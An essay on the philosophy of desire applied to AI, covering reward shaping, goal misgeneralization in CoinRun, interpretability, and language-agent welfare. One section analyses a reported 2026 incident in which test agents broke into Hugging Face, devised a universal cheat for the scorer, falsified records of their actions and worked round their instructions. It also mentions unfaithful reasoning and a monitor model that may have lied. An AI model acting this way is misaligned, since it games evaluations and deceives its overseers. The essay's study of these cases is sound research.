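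### Animals and infants

Thagard also argues that most mammals are incapable of propositional desires. A dog would seem to need a concept of itself to desire that it eat some meat, and most mammals don't recognise themselves in mirrors. He thinks they can't represent abstract relations such as causation either. Human hunger is probably much like a dog's, so if he is right, some human desires aren't propositional. If propositional desires require language, as Baumann suggests they may, infants can't have them either.

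The objection assumes that an animal can have a desire with a certain content only if it understands each part of the clause we use to report it. There are weaker ways to read the clause:

- It may describe how the desire works. Sinhababu, following Timothy Schroeder, holds that what makes Rover try to eat the meat, and not mate with it or put it in another dog's mouth, is part of what makes his state a desire that he eat it. Rover doesn't need an abstract idea of eating.
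- It may mention things that the animal doesn't represent. Baumann allows that a subject may not represent all of a desire's content. Rover's hunger moves only Rover, so perhaps nothing in his head has to stand for him.
- It may just be our way of classifying the animal's states, much as numbers are our way of classifying temperatures. Soup can be at 60 degrees without knowing any arithmetic.

An infant who reaches for a bottle can want to drink from it on any of these readings, but the weaker readings give desires coarser contents. Stephane can want some of the cake on the left without wanting some of yesterday's last cake, even if they are the same cake, because he can think of it in two ways. Rover may respond differently to the smell of meat and the sight of it, but nothing he does could show that he wants the meat and not the butcher's final delivery of the week, and there is probably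 no fact of the matter about which he wants. A theorist who accepts Sinhababu's reading also uses motivation to explain content, since what Rover tries to do with the meat helps make his desire a desire to eat it.

### Baumann's reconciliation

Baumann agrees with Wittgenstein about content but thinks Russell was right to connect desire with satisfaction. He imagines someone saying "I want to eat an apple but that won't satisfy me!" This sounds almost as odd as "It is raining but I don't believe it", the kind of remark G. E. Moore made famous. Both halves of the apple remark could be true, since the speaker might eat the apple and feel no better, but it is strange to assert both before eating it.

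The remark is paradoxical if she means that the apple won't satisfy her in any way, but not if she means that one apple won't be enough, or that she would rather have a steak and is choosing an apple only because there is nothing else but fruit. Baumann's explanation is that a rational person who believes that she wants something also believes that getting it would satisfy her to some degree, without being too unpleasant in other ways. Whether the apple does satisfy her is still a matter of cause and effect.

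Baumann tests this on a reluctant drug addict, who wants to stop taking a drug and can't. The addict knows he wants the drug, and he thinks taking it will, all things considered, leave him worse off than before. Baumann says the addict is irrational in two ways, because he wants something that by his own best judgment won't satisfy him, and because he believes that he wants it.

The addict's desire may well be irrational in some way, but his belief that he has it is hard to fault, since it is true and he has plenty of evidence for it. If he gave up the belief and went on wanting the drug, he would be no more rational, and he would be less likely to ask for help. A better claim is that a rational person tends to lose a desire once she is convinced that fulfilling it would bring her nothing. Baumann makes a similar point, but it concerns what rational people want rather than what they believe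 about their wants. On this view, Annie's remark about the apple sounds odd because we expect her to have stopped wanting it.

Even this needs a restriction. Grant and Phillips-Brown describe someone who works to make her name live on after her death. She feels satisfied only when she believes she has succeeded, and she knows she will be dead before she could believe it. She could say, without sounding paradoxical, that she wants her name to live on and that this will never satisfy her. Baumann might answer that she still thinks her aim worth choosing, since he sometimes writes something like "satisfying or choice-worthy". But Russell's theory was about relief or pleasure, and thinking an aim worth choosing is neither. Baumann's connection between wanting and expecting satisfaction holds for apples, and for most things people want for the sake of having or enjoying them, but not for everything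 a rational person can want.

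## What can be inferred about the goal of an agent trained by reward

Annie can tell us that she wants an apple and whether she expects to enjoy it, but a program that has learned to play a simple video game can't tell us what it is trying to do. We have to infer that from its behaviour, its inner workings or its training. The training looks like a good place to start, because the developers decided what to reward.

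### Reward and the three notions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action that leads to a next state. A reward function assigns a number to the step. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward in total. Later rewards usually count for less, because the training program multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

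Cessation, satisfaction and fulfilment have rough counterparts here. Suppose developers reward an agent each time it gets out of a maze:

- The agent's pursuit of the exit stops, which corresponds to cessation. It stops when the agent gets out, but also when time runs out or somebody switches the agent off.
- The training program registers a reward, which is the nearest thing to satisfaction. The match is poor, because a reward is a number that changes the agent's later behaviour and need not relieve or please anyone. It is closer to what Whyte meant by reinforcement.
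- The agent is out of the maze. This corresponds to fulfilment only if getting out is the agent's goal, which is what we are trying to discover.

Developers often stop giving rewards once training is over. The agent may then leave a thousand mazes without any reward, so nothing may correspond to satisfaction, even though the pursuit still ends and the outcome still occurs. During training, an agent may also find a way to get the reward signal without producing the outcome the signal was meant to track.

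### Different rewards, same best behaviour

An onlooker who sees only an agent's behaviour can't work out its reward function, even if the agent always does the best thing possible. This limits what the onlooker can infer about the agent's goal, if that goal is whatever the reward function rewards.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a way to change a reward function without changing the best policy. (This Russell is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist.) We give every state a number, called its potential and written Φ (phi). Whenever the agent moves from one state to the next, we add this to its reward:

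γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

A corridor of three squares in a row, with a door beyond square 3, illustrates this. The agent can step left or right, but stepping left from square 1 hits a wall and leaves the agent where it is. Going through the door gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. No other move gives a reward. Let γ be 0.5, so that each step of delay halves the value of a reward. Let Φ be 8 in square 3 and 0 everywhere else. In the table, a move's score is its reward plus half the best score available from the next square.

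| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1, left (stays in 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square 1, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | **2** | **2** |
| Square 2, left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Square 2, right | 0 | (0.5 × 8) − 0 = 4 | 4 | **4** | **4** |
| Square 3, left | 0 | (0.5 × 0) − 8 = −8 | −8 | 2 | −6 |
| Square 3, right (through the door) | 8 | (0.5 × 0) − 8 = −8 | 0 | **8** | **0** |

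With the new reward function, the agent earns nothing for going through the door, earns 4 for entering the square beside it, and loses 8 for stepping back out of that square. The best move in every square is still to the right, so both agents walk to the door and go through it. If we inferred their goals from the rewards, however, we would say that one agent is after the door and the other is after the square beside it.

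The change makes no difference because the added terms cancel along any route. An agent that starts in square 1 gains 4 when it enters square 3 and loses 8 one step later, when a loss counts for half as much. In general, the added terms cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent's later actions can't change.

Other additions can change the best policy. Klassen's (2016) slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations* describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point. According to the paper's abstract, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding a difference of potentials is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the environment.

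Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives the added rewards with one that receives only the original rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each move is. If those estimates start out higher by exactly the potentials, the two learners make the same updates at every step, and for a broad class of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. In the corridor, one learner gets a reward for entering square 3, while the other starts with a higher estimate of that square's value. A theory based on the rewards an agent received could still distinguish the two learners, but one based only on behaviour could not.

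If we do know more about the environment, the range of possible rewards is wider still. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly how much optimal behaviour reveals about the reward in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. An agent that never steps left in the corridor would behave the same whether the penalty for a step left was 1 or 1,000. If an agent sometimes makes mistakes, and makes bad ones less often than slight ones, its behaviour reveals more, because the frequency of a mistake indicates how bad it is. Even then, we can't rule out the changes to the reward that Ng and colleagues described.

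### Maximising a reward or minimising its opposite

So far we have assumed that the agent is good at achieving its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption because they are concerned with machines that try to learn what people want by watching them, and people are not perfectly rational. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, *R*, and a "planner", *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's skills and biases.

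The same behaviour then fits many pairs of reward function and competence. An agent that walks down the corridor to the door may value the door at 8 and always choose the best move, or value it at −8 and always choose the worst, because maximising *R* and minimising −*R* lead to the same acts. Exchanging apples and pears in Karl's two boxes changed his beliefs along with his desires, whereas this exchange changes the agent's competence along with its reward function.

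Any reward function fits any behaviour if we suppose that the planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. Another pair of planner and reward function that always fits gives the agent a reward of 1 for whatever it does in each situation. On that description, even Russell's river would count as getting what it wants at every point in its course.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds hardly anything to the program, so the perverse agent is about as simple as the sensible one. The pairs that explain nothing are among the simplest, while a realistic account of a person's biases would probably take a much longer program.

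Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help either, since the perverse agent would behave like the sensible one in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour or a plausible goal. They call these "normative assumptions" and say that we can't derive them from observation alone. They think people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational.

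A motivational account of desire already contains one assumption of this kind. On that account, desiring an outcome means being disposed to bring it about, so an agent that always avoids an outcome doesn't desire it. The perverse agent is then the sensible one misdescribed, which seems right for the corridor. But the assumption can't be that agents always succeed, because the inefficient police force wanted to make arrests and mostly failed. At some point between the police and the perverse agent, failure becomes evidence of a different goal, and the behaviour alone doesn't show where that point is.

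Developers know more than an onlooker because they wrote the reward function and know that training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. This gives them good reason to reject the perverse reading of an agent that does well in training, but not to assume that the agent's goal is what they rewarded.

### The coin or the far end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this assumption with the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and touching it ended the episode. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere the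 agent could reach.

The agent generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level, still jumping over obstacles and avoiding enemies on the way. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

Counting coins would have been misleading, because an agent on its way to the right often bumps into the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava and to keep from getting stuck.

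"The far end of the level" is itself ambiguous. The agent might have been trying to touch the end wall, or just to keep moving right. To separate these goals, Langosco and colleagues made a wall that the agent could walk through:

| Possible goal | Coin at the far end | Coin somewhere else | End wall the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Goes to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
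| Touch the end wall | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Stays at the wall or returns to it |
| Keep moving right | Goes to the end | Goes to the end | Goes through the wall |
| What the agent did | Went to the end | Usually went to the end | Went through the wall all 114 times it got there |

The researchers also examined the agent's two parts, an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the actor's training. They compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. But in the levels with the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall, and the actor still moved the agent through it.

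In this agent, the critic's estimate is the closest thing to an expectation of satisfaction, and the actor's moves are the closest thing to a disposition to act. Baumann thinks that a rational person's expectations of satisfaction and dispositions to act should agree, but the agent's critic and actor disagreed. To predict what the agent will do, we have to use the actor rather than the critic.

Other experiments by the same group show the same pattern. In one, an agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and it needed keys to open them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers tested it with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though half of them were useless. In another experiment, they rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It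 chose the gem 89% of the time. They consider this a mistake if the developers wanted the agent to collect lines, but a success if they wanted it to collect yellow things.

So was the CoinRun agent's goal the coin or the far end of the level? Theories of content give different answers:

- If content depends on dispositions, the goal was to move right, and this was already true before anyone moved the coin.
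- If it depends on what caused the reward in training, the goal was the coin, because the game gave a reward for touching the coin and not for reaching the wall.
- If it depends on what the developers designed the agent to do, the goal was again the coin.

This resembles the dispute over whether the frog is trying to catch food or small dark moving things. The coin explains why training favoured going right, but it doesn't seem to have guided the agent's moves. So if the agent had a goal, "moving right" seems to describe it better. Anyone who maintains that the goal was the coin has to say that the agent ran past what it wanted in level after level, even though it had every ability it needed to reach it.

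In the early CoinRun experiments, each training run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor, and the agents could only play one kind of game. The experiments show that training with the right reward can produce the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in larger systems.

### Measuring whether there is a goal

We might ask whether an agent has a goal at all before asking which goal it has. Langosco and colleagues used a measure that compares two explanations of a system's path through a grid: either the system is an agent heading for some square, or it is a "device" that responds by a fixed rule to whatever is immediately in front of it. They calculated how probable the path was under each explanation, averaging over all possible goals for the agent and all possible rules for the device.

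The measure was tested on paths constructed to imitate different kinds of success and failure. It gave a probability of more than 99.9% that the system was an agent both when the path led to the correct square and when it led by the shortest route to a square that used to contain the reward. When the system wandered at random until it happened on a route it had memorised, the probability was about 7%. So the measure can distinguish a system with the wrong goal from one with no goal.

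The result depends on what the researchers assumed. They considered only goals of reaching a particular square, and supposed that an agent usually takes the best available step and sometimes a random one. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann think nobody can avoid, and it excludes the perverse agent. Langosco and colleagues add that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments, where it is also hard to say which goals to consider.

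Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, describe a method for interpreting agents whose reward function and inner workings are unavailable. An observer chooses a vocabulary for describing situations, records what the agent tends to do in each, and suggests desires it might have, such as delivering soup. The method then estimates how far the agent's behaviour supports each suggestion. If much of the behaviour remains unexplained, the observer can suggest more desires. This may work well for predicting and correcting an agent, but it can only test desires the observer has thought of. For example, an observer with no term for "moving right" would probably have concluded from the training levels that the CoinRun agent wanted coins.

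### What it would take for a trained agent to want something

Some writers on AI use "want" in a purely behavioural sense, which leaves open whether the system feels anything. A system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back towards that outcome whatever gets in its way. A chess program wants to checkmate you because it steers the game towards checkmate however you move. The CoinRun agent wants to go right because it gets past every monster between it and the end of the level.

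This sense of wanting is enough to predict what a system will do, as long as we specify which obstacles it can overcome. A chess program can respond to any legal move but does nothing if somebody tips over the board. Its goal is checkmate in the game as the program represents it, so we shouldn't expect it to defend the board. We also have to specify which system has the goal. A route-finding program will find a way round any roadblock to the address we type in, but it will do the same for a different address a minute later. The goal of reaching one particular address therefore belongs to the program together with our request. We can also ask whether a language model's goal belongs to the model alone or to the model together with its prompt.

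Others think that a trained agent can have desires in the ordinary sense. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, imagine a self-driving taxi called Tesber, whose main goal is to maximise profit. A man is lying in a narrow lane at night. Tesber calculates that stopping would cause a delay and that nobody would find out, so it runs him over. They argue that Tesber is blameworthy in one sense, because its behaviour shows that it doesn't care about the man. This can be literally true only if Tesber can have desires.

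They consider several theories of desire. If desires are dispositions to act, as Smith held, Tesber has one, because it tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make a profit. They answer the objection that a taxi that can't talk has no beliefs by arguing that an account of belief strict enough to exclude Tesber would probably exclude infants and most animals too. If desires are states with a certain function, Tesber's states can get their functions from its designers or from its own learning. If desires are dispositions to have feelings, they think it is an open question whether Tesber has any.

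Altehenger and colleagues rely most on Schroeder's reward theory, in the form that he and Nomy Arpaly defend. On this theory, someone wants *p* for its own sake if representing *p* makes a positive learning signal more likely. In their example, Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. His brain responds to the smile by strengthening the connection between seeing her step and making his own, so he is more likely to respond in the same way next time. Because smiles have this effect on him, he wants people to smile at him. Many artificial agents learn in a similar way, so the theory implies that they can have desires too.

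This is a serious argument that reinforcement learning can give an agent goals that are more than a useful way of talking. The argument is less helpful for finding out what an agent wants. Altehenger and colleagues stipulate that Tesber's goal is profit. If short journeys had always been the most profitable during training, Tesber's goal could have been either profit or short journeys, and their argument provides no way to decide which.

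The reward theory also gives odd results for the CoinRun agent. During training, the game detected contact with the coin and gave the reward. If we count the game's record of the contact as one of the agent's representations, the agent wanted the coin, though it would later run past it. If we don't, it isn't clear that the agent represented the coin at all. And if the developers switch off learning after training, representing an outcome no longer makes any learning signal more likely. The theory then seems to imply that the agent has lost its desires, although it goes on playing as before. A defender might reply that Louis would still want smiles if an injury stopped him from learning, but would then have to say what the desire consists in after the injury.

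A third group thinks that wanting requires something ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't provide. *Machine wanting* (2013) argues that wants are physical things, not propositions, so a machine that works by logic alone will never have any.

On this account, something has a goal when it moves within a larger field that directs it, and can stray from its course and return. The field may be virtual, so a standard computer might simulate wanting, though new hardware might do it better.

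Following a late suggestion by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, *Desire homuncularism* argues that a system really cares about something only if its parts have simpler cares of their own. In its example, a corporation can replace an employee and go on seeking profit, but a volunteer club's aims change when members join or leave, because those aims come from what the members want. Somebody could fool the corporation by altering the numbers in a spreadsheet, but to fool the club they would have to fool each member separately. On this view, the goals of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, are like a thermostat's, because many different states of the world would satisfy them equally well.

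A system that checks an outcome in several independent ways is harder to fool with a substitute, so there is more reason to say that its goal is the real thing. But the checks don't obviously have to come from parts that care. A taxi could compare its bank balance with its mileage and its passengers' receipts without any of its instruments needing to want anything. Caring parts also don't guarantee a determinate goal, since a person whose cells are all working normally can still enjoy imitation cherries.

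### When it matters which goal an agent has

It makes no practical difference which goal an agent has if every possible goal leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless if all the candidates have the same results in the intended use. If the coin were always at the far right, users of the CoinRun agent would not need to know whether it was pursuing coins.

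The difficulty begins when the situation changes. Suppose an agent can pull a lever that gives it an apple half the time and a pear half the time. One reward function gives 1 for either fruit. Another gives 5 for an apple and −3 for a pear. A pull is worth 1 on average under both, so both give the agent the same reason to pull. If the lever then starts giving only pears, a pull is still worth 1 under the first function but −3 under the second. By choosing other pairs of values that average 1, we could make that pull worth any amount.

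Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a reward can depend on how an action turns out, and enough actions turn out differently in the new environment, then many kinds of evidence from the old environment place almost no limit on what the reward function favours in the new one. Reward functions inferred from behaviour could still often be right, but the reason would have to be something other than the evidence, such as the learning program's tendency to select some reward functions over others.

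Developers can reduce the ambiguity by training the agent in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later found it wherever it was placed. Varied training of this kind changes the agent's goal, so it doesn't show what goal an agent had without that training. To find that out, developers have to move the coin and watch what the existing agent does.

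## Language-model agents, their stated goals and their welfare

Some recent AI agents resemble Anscombe's man with the shopping list, because developers write their goals in English. It may seem that we can find out what such an agent wants just by reading those goals.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes agents built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text in response to text. Developers connect the model to files that record the agent's observations, plans and goals in English. Another part of the program passes the relevant lines to the model when the agent has to decide what to do. In 2023, Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with such agents and gave one the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited everybody in town, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

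Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a language-model agent's desire that *p* is a sentence in its memory to the effect that it desires *p*.

### What a goal sentence settles

A sentence about a goal can be inside a system without expressing the system's own goal. We need separate evidence for each of these claims:

- The sentence is present. It may be in the agent's memory, in its prompt (the text that somebody gives the model) or in its reasoning trace, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.
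- The system represents what the sentence says, so it would respond in much the same way to a paraphrase.
- This representation guides what the system does, in the way that a goal would.

Suppose someone asks the party planner to summarise an email from a resident who wants to cancel the party. The resident's goal is now in the prompt, and an accurate summary would be some evidence that the model represents it, but the planner does nothing to cancel the party. Conversely, the CoinRun agent moved right without a written instruction to do so.

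All three claims seem to be true of the planner's own goal. The sentence is in its memory, and the planner does things that make sense only for a party, such as asking the guests what they would enjoy. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that without this goal, little would connect all its conversations. A further test would be to delete the sentence and see whether the invitations stopped.

The sentence stating an agent's goal also helps identify the goal's content. The CoinRun agent's behaviour in training fitted both "get the coin" and "move right", but those two sentences clearly differ in meaning. However, an English sentence gets its meaning from how people use English, and the agent's state may not have the same meaning. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls it "tricky" to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words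 or also about the world. He thinks models arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use.

### Reading beliefs and goals inside a system

Chalmers wants researchers to look inside AI systems and identify their propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. This requires knowing more than which concepts are active, because if *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also requires knowing the system's attitude to a proposition, because a system may believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group without having this as its goal.

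David Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system records the important attitudes of the first as they come and go. For a chess program, the log might begin with the goal of winning, then record a judgment, with a probability of 0.8, that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. This is the problem David Lewis posed about Karl, of working out a person's attitudes from the physical facts about him, but with better evidence. Researchers can inspect nearly everything in a program and find out what it would do in other conditions, which nobody can do with Karl's brain.

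Chalmers examines four current methods, and all of them are better at finding beliefs than goals.

In causal tracing, researchers disrupt a model's internal activity and then restore it piece by piece to find which parts matter for a particular answer. Meng and colleagues used it in 2022 to find where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. They then edited that part to place the tower in Rome, and the model began advising people to fly to Rome to see it. The edit was fragile, since the model still didn't name the Eiffel Tower when asked about a tower in Rome. Chalmers suggests that researchers might extend the method to goals by tracing sentences that begin "My goal is that". But this would show what makes the model state a goal, which might not be what makes it pursue one.

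Probes are small programs that researchers train to detect a pattern in a network's activity. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes to detect from its activity whether, for example, square e4 held a black tile. When they altered the activity to match a white tile there, the network's moves better suited a board with a white tile on that square. This is good evidence that the network represents the board. But to train the probes, the researchers had to know where the tiles were. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are.

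A network's goals are difficult to identify because beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. If a network plays a board game well, its beliefs about the board will usually match the board, but its goal may be unmet for as long as the network has it. So we can't find a state that represents winning as a goal by looking for the state that occurs when the network has won.

Sparse auto-encoders break a model's activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied one with 34 million features to Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. Another was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers doubts that this feature shows a concept of sycophancy, let alone a goal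 of flattering people, because someone can be sycophantic without having the concept. He thinks it looks more like a character trait.

The remaining method is to read the model's written reasoning, which already consists of sentences and often mentions goals. Chalmers says the method's main weakness is that this reasoning is often unfaithful. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models gave false accounts of why they reached their answers. Written reasoning is also likely to leave out important attitudes.

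There may be no single correct log of an agent's beliefs and desires, even with perfect methods. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) raises this difficulty for interpretivism, the view that an agent's beliefs and desires are whatever would make the best sense of its behaviour and internal organisation. If several incompatible sets make equally good sense of an agent, the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. We would then have to give up interpretivism or justify stricter constraints on interpretation.

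Chalmers accepts that theories based only on how a system uses a state often leave its content indeterminate. He reports that philosophers increasingly combine use with information, meaning the facts that a state normally goes with. In Karl's case, information settled the choice between apples and pears because he had watched an assistant fill the boxes. A model that has learned only from text has made no such observation, so its connection to apples depends on what people have written about them. This may be enough, since people often learn about distant things by reading, but they usually already have some other contact with the world.

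### A dispute over what some agents were after

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must exploit known security flaws. Some of the agents broke into the machine-learning platform Hugging Face. People then disagreed about what the agents had wanted, in the behavioural sense.

OpenAI first said that the models had been trying to obtain the test solutions, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. The files accessed seemed to support this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer assets accessed were solutions to challenges from ExploitGym and another test, CyberGym, stored in five datasets.

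METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reached a different conclusion. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the automated scorer worked. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other. Several findings support their judgment:

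- The agents could already produce the code that served as proof of success in any of their tasks, so they had little need to steal it. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, says that they had a universal cheat within four hours.
- The agents believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code and would fail them for cheating.
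- Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's own developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way.

The files don't count against this, because an agent looking for information about the scorer might well open the same datasets as one looking for answers. The agents' beliefs distinguish the two motives. One of those beliefs was false, since OpenAI hadn't set up the check they were worried about. Stalnaker's definition of desire, which allows for false beliefs, suits this case, but Russell's theory does not. The attack tailed off partly because many of the agents' runs had ended, and nobody has suggested that the agents wanted their runs to end.

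Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the break-in as an attempt to cover up cheating. This is compatible with METR's account, because the agents may have wanted to understand the scorer so they could hide the cheating from it, and to hide the cheating so they could pass. Fortune also reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board related to the hardest 22%. This shows where the agents directed their effort, but is consistent with any of these motives.

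It is harder to say whether each agent wanted to pass its own task or wanted the whole group to succeed. METR found that some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the others. But agents often recruited volunteers who had little of their budget left, and some volunteers believed the scorer would fail them anyway, so these volunteers had little to lose. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment abandoned its own attempt minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its own task too high. This suggests it put its own task first and helped the others when that risked little. Other agents may have had different priorities, and one researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases.

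All this relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which may be unfaithful. METR did find one reason to trust it. The agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, though many were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small-scale fakes.

A more serious weakness is that the transcripts were too long for people to read. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and METR couldn't rule out that it had lied. The evidence makes METR's account more likely than the explanation that the agents were trying to steal answers, but it doesn't establish every agent's goal.

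The incident also shows how far a stated goal can be from the goal an agent pursues. The instructions told the agents to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail if they did anything else. The agents discussed this instruction at length, so they did represent it, and it affected what they did, but they treated it as a fact about the scorer that they had to get round. Anyone who used the prompt to predict their behaviour would have been wrong about the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack.

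### What does a subject good

If an agent can want something, we can ask whether getting it would be good for the agent. On the standard desire theory of well-being, as Heathwood describes it, fulfilment is what benefits us, and fulfilling a stronger desire benefits us more.

Cessation can't be what matters for welfare, because then a pill that erased all our desires would do us as much good as getting everything we wanted. Satisfaction is more plausible, but Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a well-known argument against relying on pleasant experiences. In it, a machine would give you any experience you chose, on condition that you could never again fulfil your desires in the real world. Many people think that life in the machine would be considerably worse for them than life outside it. If they are right, welfare takes more than feeling pleased.

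Some philosophers might require both fulfilment and satisfaction for a benefit, so that the woman who never hears of the stranger's recovery gets none. The requirement matters greatly for AI because, if fulfilment alone is enough, a system that feels nothing could still benefit, provided it has desires.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires on most leading theories. The party planner is disposed to bring about a party, its behaviour is easy to interpret as rational, and a sentence in its memory has a meaning and affects what it does. They conclude that, on a desire theory, such agents have well-being. They don't claim to have proved this, but they think the possibility should change how we treat these systems. The argument fails if wanting something requires a disposition to feel pleasure at the thought that one has it and language agents can't feel anything.

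Not every kind of goal seems to matter for well-being, either. Chalmers suggests that a thermostat has goals, such as the goal that the temperature is 70 degrees, in a broad sense that doesn't require a mind. Goals in this sense may help predict what a system will do. But hardly anyone would say that warming the room benefits the thermostat, so a desire theorist needs a narrower sense of "goal".

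### Being disposed to act and being attracted

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of "desire", being disposed to try to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. He holds that only desires in the second, narrower sense count towards well-being.

In one of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both crave the last slice of pizza. You say you are full and let your friend have it, because you think this is right. You go on craving the slice all evening, but you wouldn't change your decision. In the behavioural sense, you did what you most wanted, yet it seems that eating the slice would have been better for you. In another example, a smoker spends a month resisting intense cravings. Every day he does what he most wants by not smoking, but he is miserable all month. Heathwood can explain both cases by saying that you were genuinely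 attracted to the pizza and the smoker to cigarettes.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that a language agent could meet this requirement, and count as genuinely attracted to an action, if it became disposed to perform that action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. This condition would exclude habits and drug addiction, and probably also Quinn's man who turns on radios.

But this test gives the wrong answer in Heathwood's other cases. The smoker resolves to quit by ordinary reasoning about his health, so on this test he would be genuinely attracted to not smoking, and his miserable month would count as a good one. Heathwood also warns against identifying the relevant desires by their origins. He thinks what matters is the way a person wants something.

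*AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing accounts of genuine desire conflict with our judgments about particular cases. It introduces two theories meant to fit those judgments better, and both suggest that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all. But if genuine desire requires conscious experience, a system without experience would have no well-being based on such desires, however clear its goals were.

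### When there is no fact about what an agent wanted

Suppose that the party planner does have desires of the kind that count. Whether an event benefits it still depends on what its desire is for. Its goal might be that a party takes place, that it finishes planning one, or that its memory records a successful party. These come apart in some situations:

| What happens | Goal: a party takes place | Goal: it finishes the plan | Goal: its memory records a party |
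|---|---|---|---|
| It plans the party, which takes place, and records it | Fulfilled | Fulfilled | Fulfilled |
| It finishes the plan, but the developers stop the simulation on 13 February | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled | Unfulfilled |
| Before it has made a plan, somebody adds a false record of a party to its memory and it stops | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Fulfilled |
| The developers stop the simulation before it has done anything | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled | Unfulfilled |

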